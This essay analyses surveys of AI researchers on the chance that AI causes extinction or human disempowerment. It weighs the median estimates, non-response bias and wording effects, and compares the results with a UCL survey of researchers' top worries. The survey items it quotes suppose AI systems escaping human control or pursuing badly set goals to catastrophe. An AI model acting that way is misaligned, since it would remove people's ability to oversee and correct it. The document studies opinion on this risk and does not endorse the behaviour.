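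The 2023 results put limits on the same shares. At most 36 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of zero, since 64 percent gave a probability above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. At least 57.8 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 1 percent or more, because that many gave 5 percent or more. At most one in ten gave 50 percent or more, because one in ten gave 25 percent or more.

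Grace and colleagues conclude that "the majority of AI researchers thought there was a nontrivial risk" of extinction or a similar catastrophe. This is true of the people who answered, if 5 percent counts as nontrivial. But on the "extremely bad" question, only 58 percent of respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more. About four in ten put it lower, a far larger minority than the dissenters in climate science. A risk of at least 5 percent is therefore the consensus of the field only if 58 percent agreement counts as consensus.

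### Optimists who see a real chance of disaster

It would be natural to guess that the respondents who gave catastrophe a substantial probability are the field's pessimists. Most of them are not. When Grace and colleagues added up each person's two good outcomes and two bad ones, 68.3 percent of respondents had given the good outcomes more weight. Of these optimists, 48.4 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. As a share of everyone who answered, that is

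$$0.683 \times 0.484 = 0.331,$$

or about 33 percent. Since 57.8 percent of all respondents gave at least 5 percent, optimists make up more than half of that group. The remaining 25 percent or so come from the 31.7 percent of respondents who were not optimists, which means that nearly eight in ten of the non-optimists gave at least 5 percent. Pessimism does go with a higher estimate of disaster, as one would expect, but there are so many more optimists that they outnumber the others anyway.

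A respondent might, for example, put 20 percent on an extremely good outcome, 40 percent on a good one, 20 percent on a neutral one and 10 percent on each of the two bad ones. This person expects AI to benefit humanity but also sees a 10 percent chance of something like extinction. The two views are compatible, just as a patient can expect an operation to succeed and still see a 10 percent chance of dying from it.

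Among the pessimists, 58.6 percent also gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. Reports that "most AI researchers are optimistic" and that "most AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe" can therefore both be accurate, and some researchers fit both descriptions.

### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Of the four questions, only the "extremely bad" question dates back to 2016. That year, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015, and 21 percent responded. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors, a random half of those who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and 17 percent responded. The general and loss-of-control questions first appeared in that survey. The 2023 survey added the 100-year question and four more venues.

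The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent all three times. The table shows the mean probability respondents gave each outcome.

| Long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
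| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Across the three surveys, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes rose by half and then fell back, while the median stayed the same. Much of the rise came from the top of the distribution. For example, if an additional 6 percent of respondents answered 50 percent instead of zero, the mean would rise by 3 percentage points, but the median might not move. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in both later surveys.

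The evidence is mixed on whether researchers became less afraid of extinction between 2022 and 2023. On the "extremely bad" question, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. Answers to the direct questions changed little. The mean went from 15.7 to 16.2 percent for the general question and from 20.5 to 19.4 percent for the loss of control question, and the medians and interquartile ranges of both were identical in the two years.

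Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so the comparison is rough. Given the two sample sizes, the true change in the mean answer could plausibly range from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. A fall of 5 points, like the one on the "extremely bad" question, is unlikely.

The drop on that question may be due more to a change in who answered than to a change in people's views. In 2022, 73 percent of respondents finished the questionnaire, compared with 95 percent in 2023, and those who didn't finish may have cared less about the subject. The additional venues are a less likely explanation, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar views to the full sample.

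Answers to the direct questions about an extinction-level outcome changed little between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared in between and respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. This suggests that the letters did not greatly raise the field's estimates of such an outcome, unless something else cancelled their effect.

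AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024. In its FAQ, written after the journal article appeared in October 2025, it described the results as "coming soon".

### Answers that do not fit together

The mean answer was 9 percent for the "extremely bad" question and 16.2 percent for the general question about an extinction-level outcome. One would expect the "extremely bad" question to get the higher answers, because it covers lesser disasters as well as extinction-level ones. Respondents to that question also had to assume that machines surpass people at everything, which ought to make an AI catastrophe more likely.

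On average, the same researchers gave a larger probability when the organisers asked about extinction-level outcomes directly. The gap of 7 points is too large to be sampling luck in groups of this size. It also can't be due to a difference in who answered, because the 1,321 respondents to the general question were randomly selected from those who had already answered the "extremely bad" question. A plausible reason is the form of the answer. Someone who divides 100 points among five boxes may be reluctant to put almost nothing in one box or 50 in the last, whereas the direct question has one blank for any number.

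Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a hint that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined were extinction-level. That may be correct, but the means differ too much for the two questions to be interchangeable, because the most worried respondents answered them differently.

The loss-of-control question raises a different puzzle. Every future in which humanity dies out because people cannot control AI is also a future in which AI advances have led to extinction, and the general question includes other routes too, such as deliberate misuse. For anyone with consistent beliefs,

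$$P(\text{extinction-level outcome through loss of control}) \le P(\text{extinction-level outcome from AI by any route}).$$

The median was 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI by any route, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody got both questions. But respondents got one question or the other at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs, and consistent people would have produced this order only by luck.

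AI Impacts noticed the same reversal in 2022 and offered two explanations. One was chance, and the other was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches one's picture of what would happen. Most researchers have heard the story of humans losing control of AI many times, but a question about "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of the possible disasters themselves.

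Luck was a reasonable explanation in 2022, when about 150 people answered each question. It is much less convincing for 2023. Dividing the gap between the two means by its standard error, which measures how far such a gap typically strays by chance, gives

$$\frac{19.4 - 16.2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{26^2}{661} + \dfrac{23^2}{1321}}} \approx 2.7.$$

The wording probably changed the answers. If it made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Some respondents may also have understood the general question more narrowly than the organisers intended, for instance by blaming a catastrophe on the people who misused AI and not on "AI advances".

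The difference between the two questions is smaller than the doubling of the median suggests. On the loss-of-control question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent on the general question. This gap of about four percentage points was enough to double the median because answers cluster on round numbers. Few people choose anything between 5 and 10 percent, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once more than half of respondents answer 10 or higher.

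It is still unclear which median better reflects what the respondents believe. If each person's probability for AI by any route is at least as high as their probability for one particular route, the median for any route must also be at least as high. AI Impacts applies this reasoning to the 100-year question in the FAQ, arguing that if the median researcher sees a 5 percent chance within a century, the median for all time must be at least 5 percent. The same argument applied to the loss-of-control question would put the median for AI by any route at 10 percent or more, but the people who got the general question gave a median of 5 percent. Either respondents overestimated a familiar danger when the question mentioned losing control, or they overlooked it when the wording was vaguer.

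## How far non-response and question wording could move the survey's figures

Of the 18,459 researchers whom AI Impacts could reach in 2023, 15,681 didn't answer any questions. The respondents' figures describe the field only if the non-respondents hold similar views. They may not, because researchers who worry about an AI catastrophe have more reason to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire about the future of AI than those who find the worry silly.

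### Three researchers who got the invitation

Thomas Dietterich, one of three invited people Scientific American spoke to, declined to take the survey. He disliked the general slant of the questions and also objected that some of them told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see a careful analysis of each risk than a poll about how much to worry.

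Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism that would cause it, and that such vague talk distracts from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

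Of the three, only Dietterich stayed away because of his opinions about the subject, the kind of reason that would bias the result. Mitchell suspected, correctly, that junior people, who get less email, would reply more often. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But this hardly affects the risk figures. Among the highly cited authors who responded, 59 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 57.8 percent of all respondents.

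Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the "extremely bad" question but not to the three direct questions about an extinction-level outcome, which don't ask respondents to assume that such machines will exist. If the assumption had inflated answers to the "extremely bad" question, the direct questions should have produced lower ones. Instead, their medians were as high or higher, and their means were clearly higher.

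### How much bias it would take

Suppose that a share $p$ of the whole field holds some view, and that people who hold it are $k$ times as likely to reply as people who don't. The share $s$ who hold it among the replies is then

$$s = \frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}.$$

On the "extremely bad" question, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent. If such people were 1.37 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be

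$$p = \frac{0.578}{0.578 + 1.37 \times 0.422} = 0.50,$$

and the majority would be gone. The table applies the formula to this share and to the 38 percent who gave at least 10 percent. In each column, $k$ compares the people who hold that column's view with the people who don't.

| $k$: how many times as likely to reply | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
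| 0.5 | 73% | 55% |
| 1 (no bias) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.37 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% |

A ratio of 1.37 is not large, and the true share could be one half even if nobody replied out of zeal. With an overall response rate of 15 percent, about 17 percent of the more worried half would have replied and about 13 percent of the less worried half. Ordinary traits produced differences of that size. When Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of respondents and non-respondents, women were 66 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61 percent as common.

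If researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, their response rate would have been 34 percent, against 11 percent for the others. That is a much bigger gap than any the organisers measured, and an invitation about "AI progress" seems unlikely to have created it. Even then, this group would make up 17 percent of the people contacted, or about 3,100 researchers. Non-response bias could easily overturn the claim that *most* AI researchers see at least a 5 percent risk, but the claim that a substantial minority see at least a 10 percent risk would hold even if the bias were much larger than seems likely.

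Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the true share of researchers who see at least a 5 percent chance of extinction could be anywhere from 8 to 94 percent, barely narrower than the range the list of signatures allowed. The survey's organisers took steps to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied, and the survey is better evidence than the list only to the extent that those steps worked.

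### Grace's case that the bias is small

In an FAQ for AI Impacts, Katja Grace defends the surveys, arguing that most recipients could not have known from the vague invitation that extinction would come up. The invitation linked to earlier surveys, but the linked pages did not put extinction first. Some recipients may have recognised AI Impacts, but hardly anyone had heard of it in 2016, when the response rate was higher and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same.

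Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. In the worst case, all 492 left because of that mention and would have given an estimate below 5 percent. The share giving at least 5 percent would then drop from 57.8 to 49 percent, which is no longer a majority. Many of them must have left for other reasons, so the real effect is probably much smaller.

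Grace reasons that if the subject repelled many researchers, some would have quit on reaching it, yet 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. She also works out a pessimistic case for the direct questions. If the 5 percent who dropped out were the least concerned, and the least concerned 5 percent of the remainder skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5 percent.

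Some researchers refuse on principle, as Dietterich did. Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, though she thinks that figure is unlikely. If it were right, if all of them would have answered below 5 percent, and if everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5 percent would be 53 percent. Under the same assumptions about answers, the share would fall to half if about 16 percent of non-respondents had refused on principle.

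Non-response could also have made researchers seem less worried than they are. Those who did their undergraduate study in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The ones who responded gave a median of 10 percent on the direct questions, twice that of respondents from Europe or North America. Weighting the answers to correct for the lower response rate would raise the overall figures a little.

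Grace's best evidence comes from people who are unlikely to have replied out of worry. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median of 5 percent on the direct questions, the same as the whole group. At the other end of the scale, 10.3 percent of respondents had thought about it "a great deal", and Grace uses this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Even if every one of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5 percent, leaving them all out would give

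$$\frac{57.8 - 10.3}{100 - 10.3} = 53 \text{ percent}.$$

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that committed worriers flooded the survey and created the 5 percent median, but sceptics could still be missing. Leaving out the keenest respondents does not correct for the absence of people like Dietterich, who had plainly thought about the subject and would not have been in the low-thought group. That group may also be biased. Some people have thought little about superhuman machines because they find the idea absurd, and they may be less willing to answer questions about it than equally uninformed colleagues who find it plausible.

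The result also applies only to the median. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9 percent on the direct questions. If they were overrepresented in the survey, the mean and the share giving at least 10 percent are somewhat too high, even if the median is right.

A table in the journal article reports that 71 percent of these respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10 percent, but that figure is best ignored. The next table gives a median of 5 percent on the same question for respondents who had thought more. If 71 percent had answered above 10 percent, their median would be above 10 percent too, so at least one of the numbers is a mistake. The 71 percent is more likely to be wrong, because it is also hard to reconcile with the 38 percent of all respondents who gave at least 10 percent.

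### Lightning strikes and other rare events

Survey answers depend to some extent on how the question is worded, and even a perfect response rate would not correct for that. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be after a given number of years. The combined answers put a 50 percent chance 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

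Karger and colleagues (2023) found a far larger effect when they asked college graduates from the general public about existential risk from AI. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw the odds of several unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million, a drop that would turn 5 percent into roughly 1 in 20 million.

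The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it is unclear which mattered. Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), which introduced the study. One suspected the format, because people see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another expected the examples of rare events to matter more and suggested a test that also included common events, such as a coin landing tails. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker among experts, most of whom had already formed considered views. The first reader replied that an effect a hundred times weaker would still change the picture completely.

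Grace doubts that the effect distorts her results much. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also points to the many respondents who answered 10 percent or more, since it is unlikely that all of them meant a minuscule chance. And if thinking about rare events sharply lowered people's estimates, one would expect researchers who had thought more about the subject to give lower numbers, but they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

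The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people have a tiny number in mind before they answer. Members of the public who gave percentages in the experiment did not type 0 or 1 either. Their median was a few percent, although similar people who were asked for odds named a chance of one in many millions. Most of them probably had no number in mind until they were asked.

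Her point about researchers who had thought more is better, although worried people may think more about the subject to begin with. Quantitative training should also help. But the institute employee expected a weaker effect because experts already have considered views, and that reason does not apply to respondents who could barely remember thinking about superhuman machines. Those respondents, whose 5 percent median is Grace's best evidence against non-response bias, are the least likely to have replied out of conviction but also the least likely to have had a settled probability to report.

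Repeating the experiment on a few hundred AI researchers would be cheap. Grace knew of only one case of the effect being observed, and she notes that even if it were common, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. Someone who has just read about unlikely events such as lightning strikes may be thinking more clearly about small probabilities, or may simply be copying the scale of the examples.

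### What "disempowerment" adds

Grace says one of the survey's most serious weaknesses is that its direct questions combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment. She says the organisers chose the broader phrase because they care about any future that effectively ends humanity, even if some people are still alive.

She also suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability respondents gave. Some wrote about other dangers in the free-text boxes, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about things other than extinction. If a respondent who answered 5 percent thought permanent disempowerment four times as likely as extinction, their estimate for extinction would be 1 percent. No question in the survey shows whether such a respondent is typical.

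Extinction and disempowerment may also bring different scenarios to mind. Extinction suggests an engineered virus or a hostile machine. Disempowerment could happen without violence, if people handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. Respondents had to decide how severe a loss of control had to be to count. Two people who expected the same future could therefore give very different answers, so some of the spread in the results may not reflect disagreement about what AI will do.

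### The same event, 69 years apart

The estimates could accurately reflect what researchers think and still be poor forecasts. The extinction estimates can't be tested, but the same respondents also forecast other things.

AI Impacts asked in two ways when machines would be able to do all human work. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence, which covers every *task*. Others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

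The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey, so it is not a fluke of one year. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason but offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents estimated dates for automating particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they answered the question about occupations, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. Some may have considered physical work only when asked about jobs, or given dates for adoption rather than feasibility despite the instructions.

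Any of these would make the gap easier to understand, but none would show which date to believe. Grace and colleagues accept that if small changes in wording lead to large changes in answers, even the average answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide. They also had to discard some replies because about 200 respondents had at least once given a milestone a lower probability by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

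### A Millennium Prize problem

Events have begun to test some of the forecasts. Respondents estimated when an AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

On 20 November 2026, three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer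 checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This does not strictly fulfil the forecast. In the item's full wording, the AI gets a list of unsolved problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". Alpöge gave a good deal of input, guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But the item required only that a leading laboratory *could* build such a system within a year if it chose to. An AI that outpaces a professional mathematician on the last stretch of the Riemann hypothesis seems much less than 24 years away from that.

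A single early result does not refute a forecast of even odds by 2050, since the respondents also gave earlier dates some probability. It is also a famous case, and anyone who looks for a forecast that seems wrong will find one. Still, it suggests that the respondents were much too cautious about what AI can do, which is what AI researchers should be best at predicting. An estimate of extinction also depends on how very capable systems will behave. It depends too on how governments and companies will respond, which AI researchers have no special training in predicting.

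Even if researchers underestimated the speed of progress, it doesn't follow that they underestimated the danger. Faster progress is a reason to raise the estimate, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. But if an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would not be evidence about whether people can control that system.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Some critics would discard the numbers altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all of them fail for extinction from AI.

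Forecasters can't estimate the risk from a superintelligent machine the way insurers estimate the risk of car accidents, because no past event resembles its creation closely enough. They also have no model of technology and politics comparable to the physical model astronomers use for asteroids, which extrapolates from the many small impacts to the rare large ones. They are left with personal judgement, and a reader would want to see a good record on other questions before trusting it.

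Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record is not enough. Imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and a colleague who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. For a danger with a true probability of one in a million, the colleague's estimate is 10,000 times too high. Could anyone notice from their records? Write $\varepsilon$ for the colleague's minimum. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, the better forecaster's average lead per forecast is only about $\varepsilon^2$. Chance swamps such a small lead until the number of forecasts $N$ is roughly one divided by the lead squared:

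$$N \sim \frac{1}{(\varepsilon^2)^2} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = \frac{1}{0.01^4} = 100{,}000{,}000.$$

Nobody makes a hundred million forecasts, so in practice we can't detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. The argument is much weaker for larger probabilities. For someone whose estimates never go below 20 percent, the same formula gives about 600 forecasts, which a keen forecaster could make. The argument casts more doubt on the difference between 1 percent and one in a million than on the difference between 1 percent and 20 percent. The main difficulty with the higher estimates is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to an event unlike any other.

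Averaging many researchers' estimates does not necessarily make the result accurate. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. This works when the errors cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI researchers may share a bias, since many of them entered the field because they believe AI can change the world, which makes them readier to believe it could end the world. They say that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' aggregate numbers. They strongly disagree with the extinction statement but prefer it to such surveys because it was "admirably blunt" and did not present a fear as a measurement.

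Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about what can justify a government in restricting people's freedom, and they don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise. A reader of their essay asked whether the uncertainty also weakens their own case. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Their view that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restrictions is political rather than probabilistic.

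Grace argues that every AI policy relies on some guess about the future, and that the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She does not call the forecasts reliable. Her stronger argument is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true. The survey showed that this was false, whether or not the worried researchers are right.

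The claim that AI experts agree is about what they believe, and a well-run poll can accurately report a false belief. Poor forecasting therefore does little to weaken the 2023 survey as evidence for that claim. The survey's sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem, because respondents may have made up an answer on the spot if it depends heavily on how the question was asked. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and the organisers did not ask them to justify their answers.

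The disagreement among respondents is harder to attribute to question wording than the 5 percent figure is. Everyone who got the general question read the same words, with the same answer format and no examples of rare events, and their answers still had an interquartile range of 19 points. A different wording might have moved most of the answers up or down together, but it is unlikely to have made these researchers agree.

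## Surveys that asked about worries and priorities instead of probabilities

A research team at UCL shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of extinction probabilities. In 2024 the team surveyed AI researchers and asked what worries them about AI instead of how likely a catastrophe is.

### How the UCL team found its respondents

O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers posted on a preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024, in the categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment. It analysed 4,260 of the replies.

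Three quarters of these respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations. They worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25 percent), the United Kingdom (11 percent) and China (8 percent), although the questionnaire was only in English.

According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 87 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent saw them as roughly equal, and another 9 percent saw more risks. Respondents could give any of these answers and still assign a sizeable probability to extinction, since nearly half of the optimists in the 2023 survey of AI authors gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

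The team also borrowed a list of possible harms from a survey of the British public. Respondents could tick several, and 77 percent ticked misinformation, 65 percent the use of personal data without consent and 59 percent cybercrime. The survey's best-known result came from a more restrictive question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", to which 3,718 people responded in their own words.

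### From 3,718 replies to 51 categories

Because people answered in their own words, the team had to sort the replies into categories before counting them. It tried software first, got poor results, and then sorted them by hand. A first pass through a tenth of the replies produced 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The table shows the most common specific worries and the categories closest to an AI catastrophe.

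| Category | Share of replies | What the team put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values or under human control |
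| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

Each reply could go into up to three categories. The shares in the full list add up to about 137 percent, so quite a few respondents mentioned more than one thing when asked for one.

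The separation of existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment matters for any comparison with the 2023 survey of AI authors. That survey's questions counted disempowerment along with extinction, and one of them was specifically about losing control of AI. Someone who wrote to the UCL team about humans losing control of advanced systems was worrying about much the same thing, but may not be among the 3.4 percent. Since the categories can overlap, the share of replies in at least one of the three lies within these limits:

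$$4.0 \le \text{share in at least one category} \le 3.4 + 4.0 + 1.0 = 8.4 \text{ percent}.$$

The true figure is probably nearer the top of the range. The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8 percent, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 percent of replies mentioned at least one of them. Few replies therefore mentioned more than one, even though these categories are closely related.

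Not everyone in the three categories had a global catastrophe in mind. One reply under alignment and control was about "making increasingly high-stakes decisions" with AI that may not serve our interests, which could describe decisions in a court or hospital. Some people outside those categories may have been thinking of a catastrophe. For example, the team filed under safety a reply that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) "is approaching but we are not ready." Karanam writes that the small number alone "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

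Existential risk ranks sixteenth in the full list, but its rank depends on how finely the team divided the replies. If it were merged with the other two categories about catastrophe, it would probably rank fourth, just behind misinformation. A fair comparison, though, would also merge the four categories about how people use AI, which together account for nearly a quarter of all replies.

### Ten percent for extinction, and misinformation as the top worry

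A researcher who builds language models might name misinformation as her greatest worry even if she puts the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10 percent. She could think that outcome would most likely happen in the second half of the century, but be 95 percent sure that AI-generated falsehoods will distort elections within five years, and suspect that her own work makes this easier.

Her two answers are consistent. The first is a probability, and the second tells us only that one worry is stronger than the others:

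$$w_{\text{misinformation}} > w_{\text{extinction}}.$$

Nobody can infer how likely a survey respondent thinks extinction is from her top worry, because the same worry could be her strongest whether she put the probability of extinction at 0, 10 or 40 percent.

One might object that a 10 percent risk is too high for a sensible person to rank second. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *AI Impacts Survey* about the 2023 survey of AI authors, whose respondents often gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance but were most concerned about other things. He wrote that he would have "extreme" concern about extinction if he saw a 10 percent chance of it, and that he does have that level of concern.

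The objection has force if worry is proportional to expected harm. Suppose that the strength of a worry is the probability of an event multiplied by its badness $b$. The researcher's answers then require

$$0.95 \times b_{\text{misinformation}} > 0.10 \times b_{\text{extinction}},$$

which means that she must regard extinction as less than 9.5 times as bad as distorted elections. Hardly anyone would say that on reflection. But people don't usually worry in proportion to expected harm. A parent may lie awake over a child's exam results and hardly think about car accidents, which would be incomparably worse and are not so very rare. Worry also responds to how soon something will happen, how vividly one can picture it and whether one feels responsible.

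A top-worry question is still weak evidence about probabilities, because someone who thinks extinction likely has more reason to name it than someone who thinks it impossible. In the 2023 survey, 47 percent of the people who got the general question gave an extinction-level outcome a probability of at least 10 percent. If the UCL respondents had the same estimates, at most 18 percent of those at or above 10 percent (8.4 / 47) named a danger in the three catastrophe categories as their top worry. That upper bound assumes that everyone who named such a danger was in this group. Either most researchers with double-digit estimates worry more about something else, or the UCL respondents would have given lower estimates.

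### Concern and probability within the same group

The 2023 survey allows the two measures to be compared within the same population. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The list orders the scenarios from most to least "extreme" concern. The paper's text gives percentages for five of them, which combine "substantial" and "extreme" concern.

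1. AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (86 percent).
2. AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion (79 percent).
3. Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73 percent).
4. AI worsens economic inequality (71 percent).
5. AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73 percent).
6. Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse.
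7. A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe.
8. People spend less time with one another and more with AI.
9. Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless.
10. AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions.
11. Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in their lives.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, misinformation ranked first among the concerns and the two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth, although the median estimate for an extinction-level outcome was 5 percent. The UCL survey's low figure for existential risk therefore does not necessarily mean that its respondents would have given much lower probabilities. The thirty-year limit explains part of the pattern, since respondents who expect a catastrophe later had no reason to count it. Grace and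 colleagues also note that a scenario may seem concerning because it is likely, potentially disastrous, or both, and that their data can't separate these reasons.

The form of the question greatly affects how much concern a survey finds. More than 30 percent of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including the catastrophe caused by badly set goals. That is about nine times the share of UCL respondents whose replies fell under existential risk. People who rate each danger separately can report high concern about all eleven, while people who name only one leave out their other concerns.

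*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 272 AI experts in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts estimated the probability and severity of harm from 24 kinds of risk over five years, and also chose the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. The experts gave misaligned AI about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new measures, but it was not among their five most common concerns.

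Part of this gap may come from who answered each question, because experts rated the severity only of risks they knew well but chose their concerns from the whole list. The study also defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction, so its probabilities are not comparable to the 5 percent from the 2023 survey.

### How much the top-worry result rules out

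People sometimes take the prominence of extinction in public debate to mean that it leads most AI researchers' concerns. The UCL result is strong evidence against this. Adding the advanced AI and safety categories to the other three, and assuming that no reply fell into two of them, gives the highest possible total:

$$3.4 + 4.0 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 = 12 \text{ percent}.$$

At least 88 percent of respondents therefore named something else. Even if every reply about malicious use had referred to terrorists with engineered viruses, more than three quarters of the answers would still have concerned other things.

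Non-response is unlikely to have hidden a majority. If half of all AI researchers had a top concern in one of these five categories, they would have to have been about a seventh as likely to answer as their colleagues for the survey to find only 12 percent. The UCL team's 3.4 percent may be well off as an estimate for the whole field, but no plausible correction would raise it to 50 percent.

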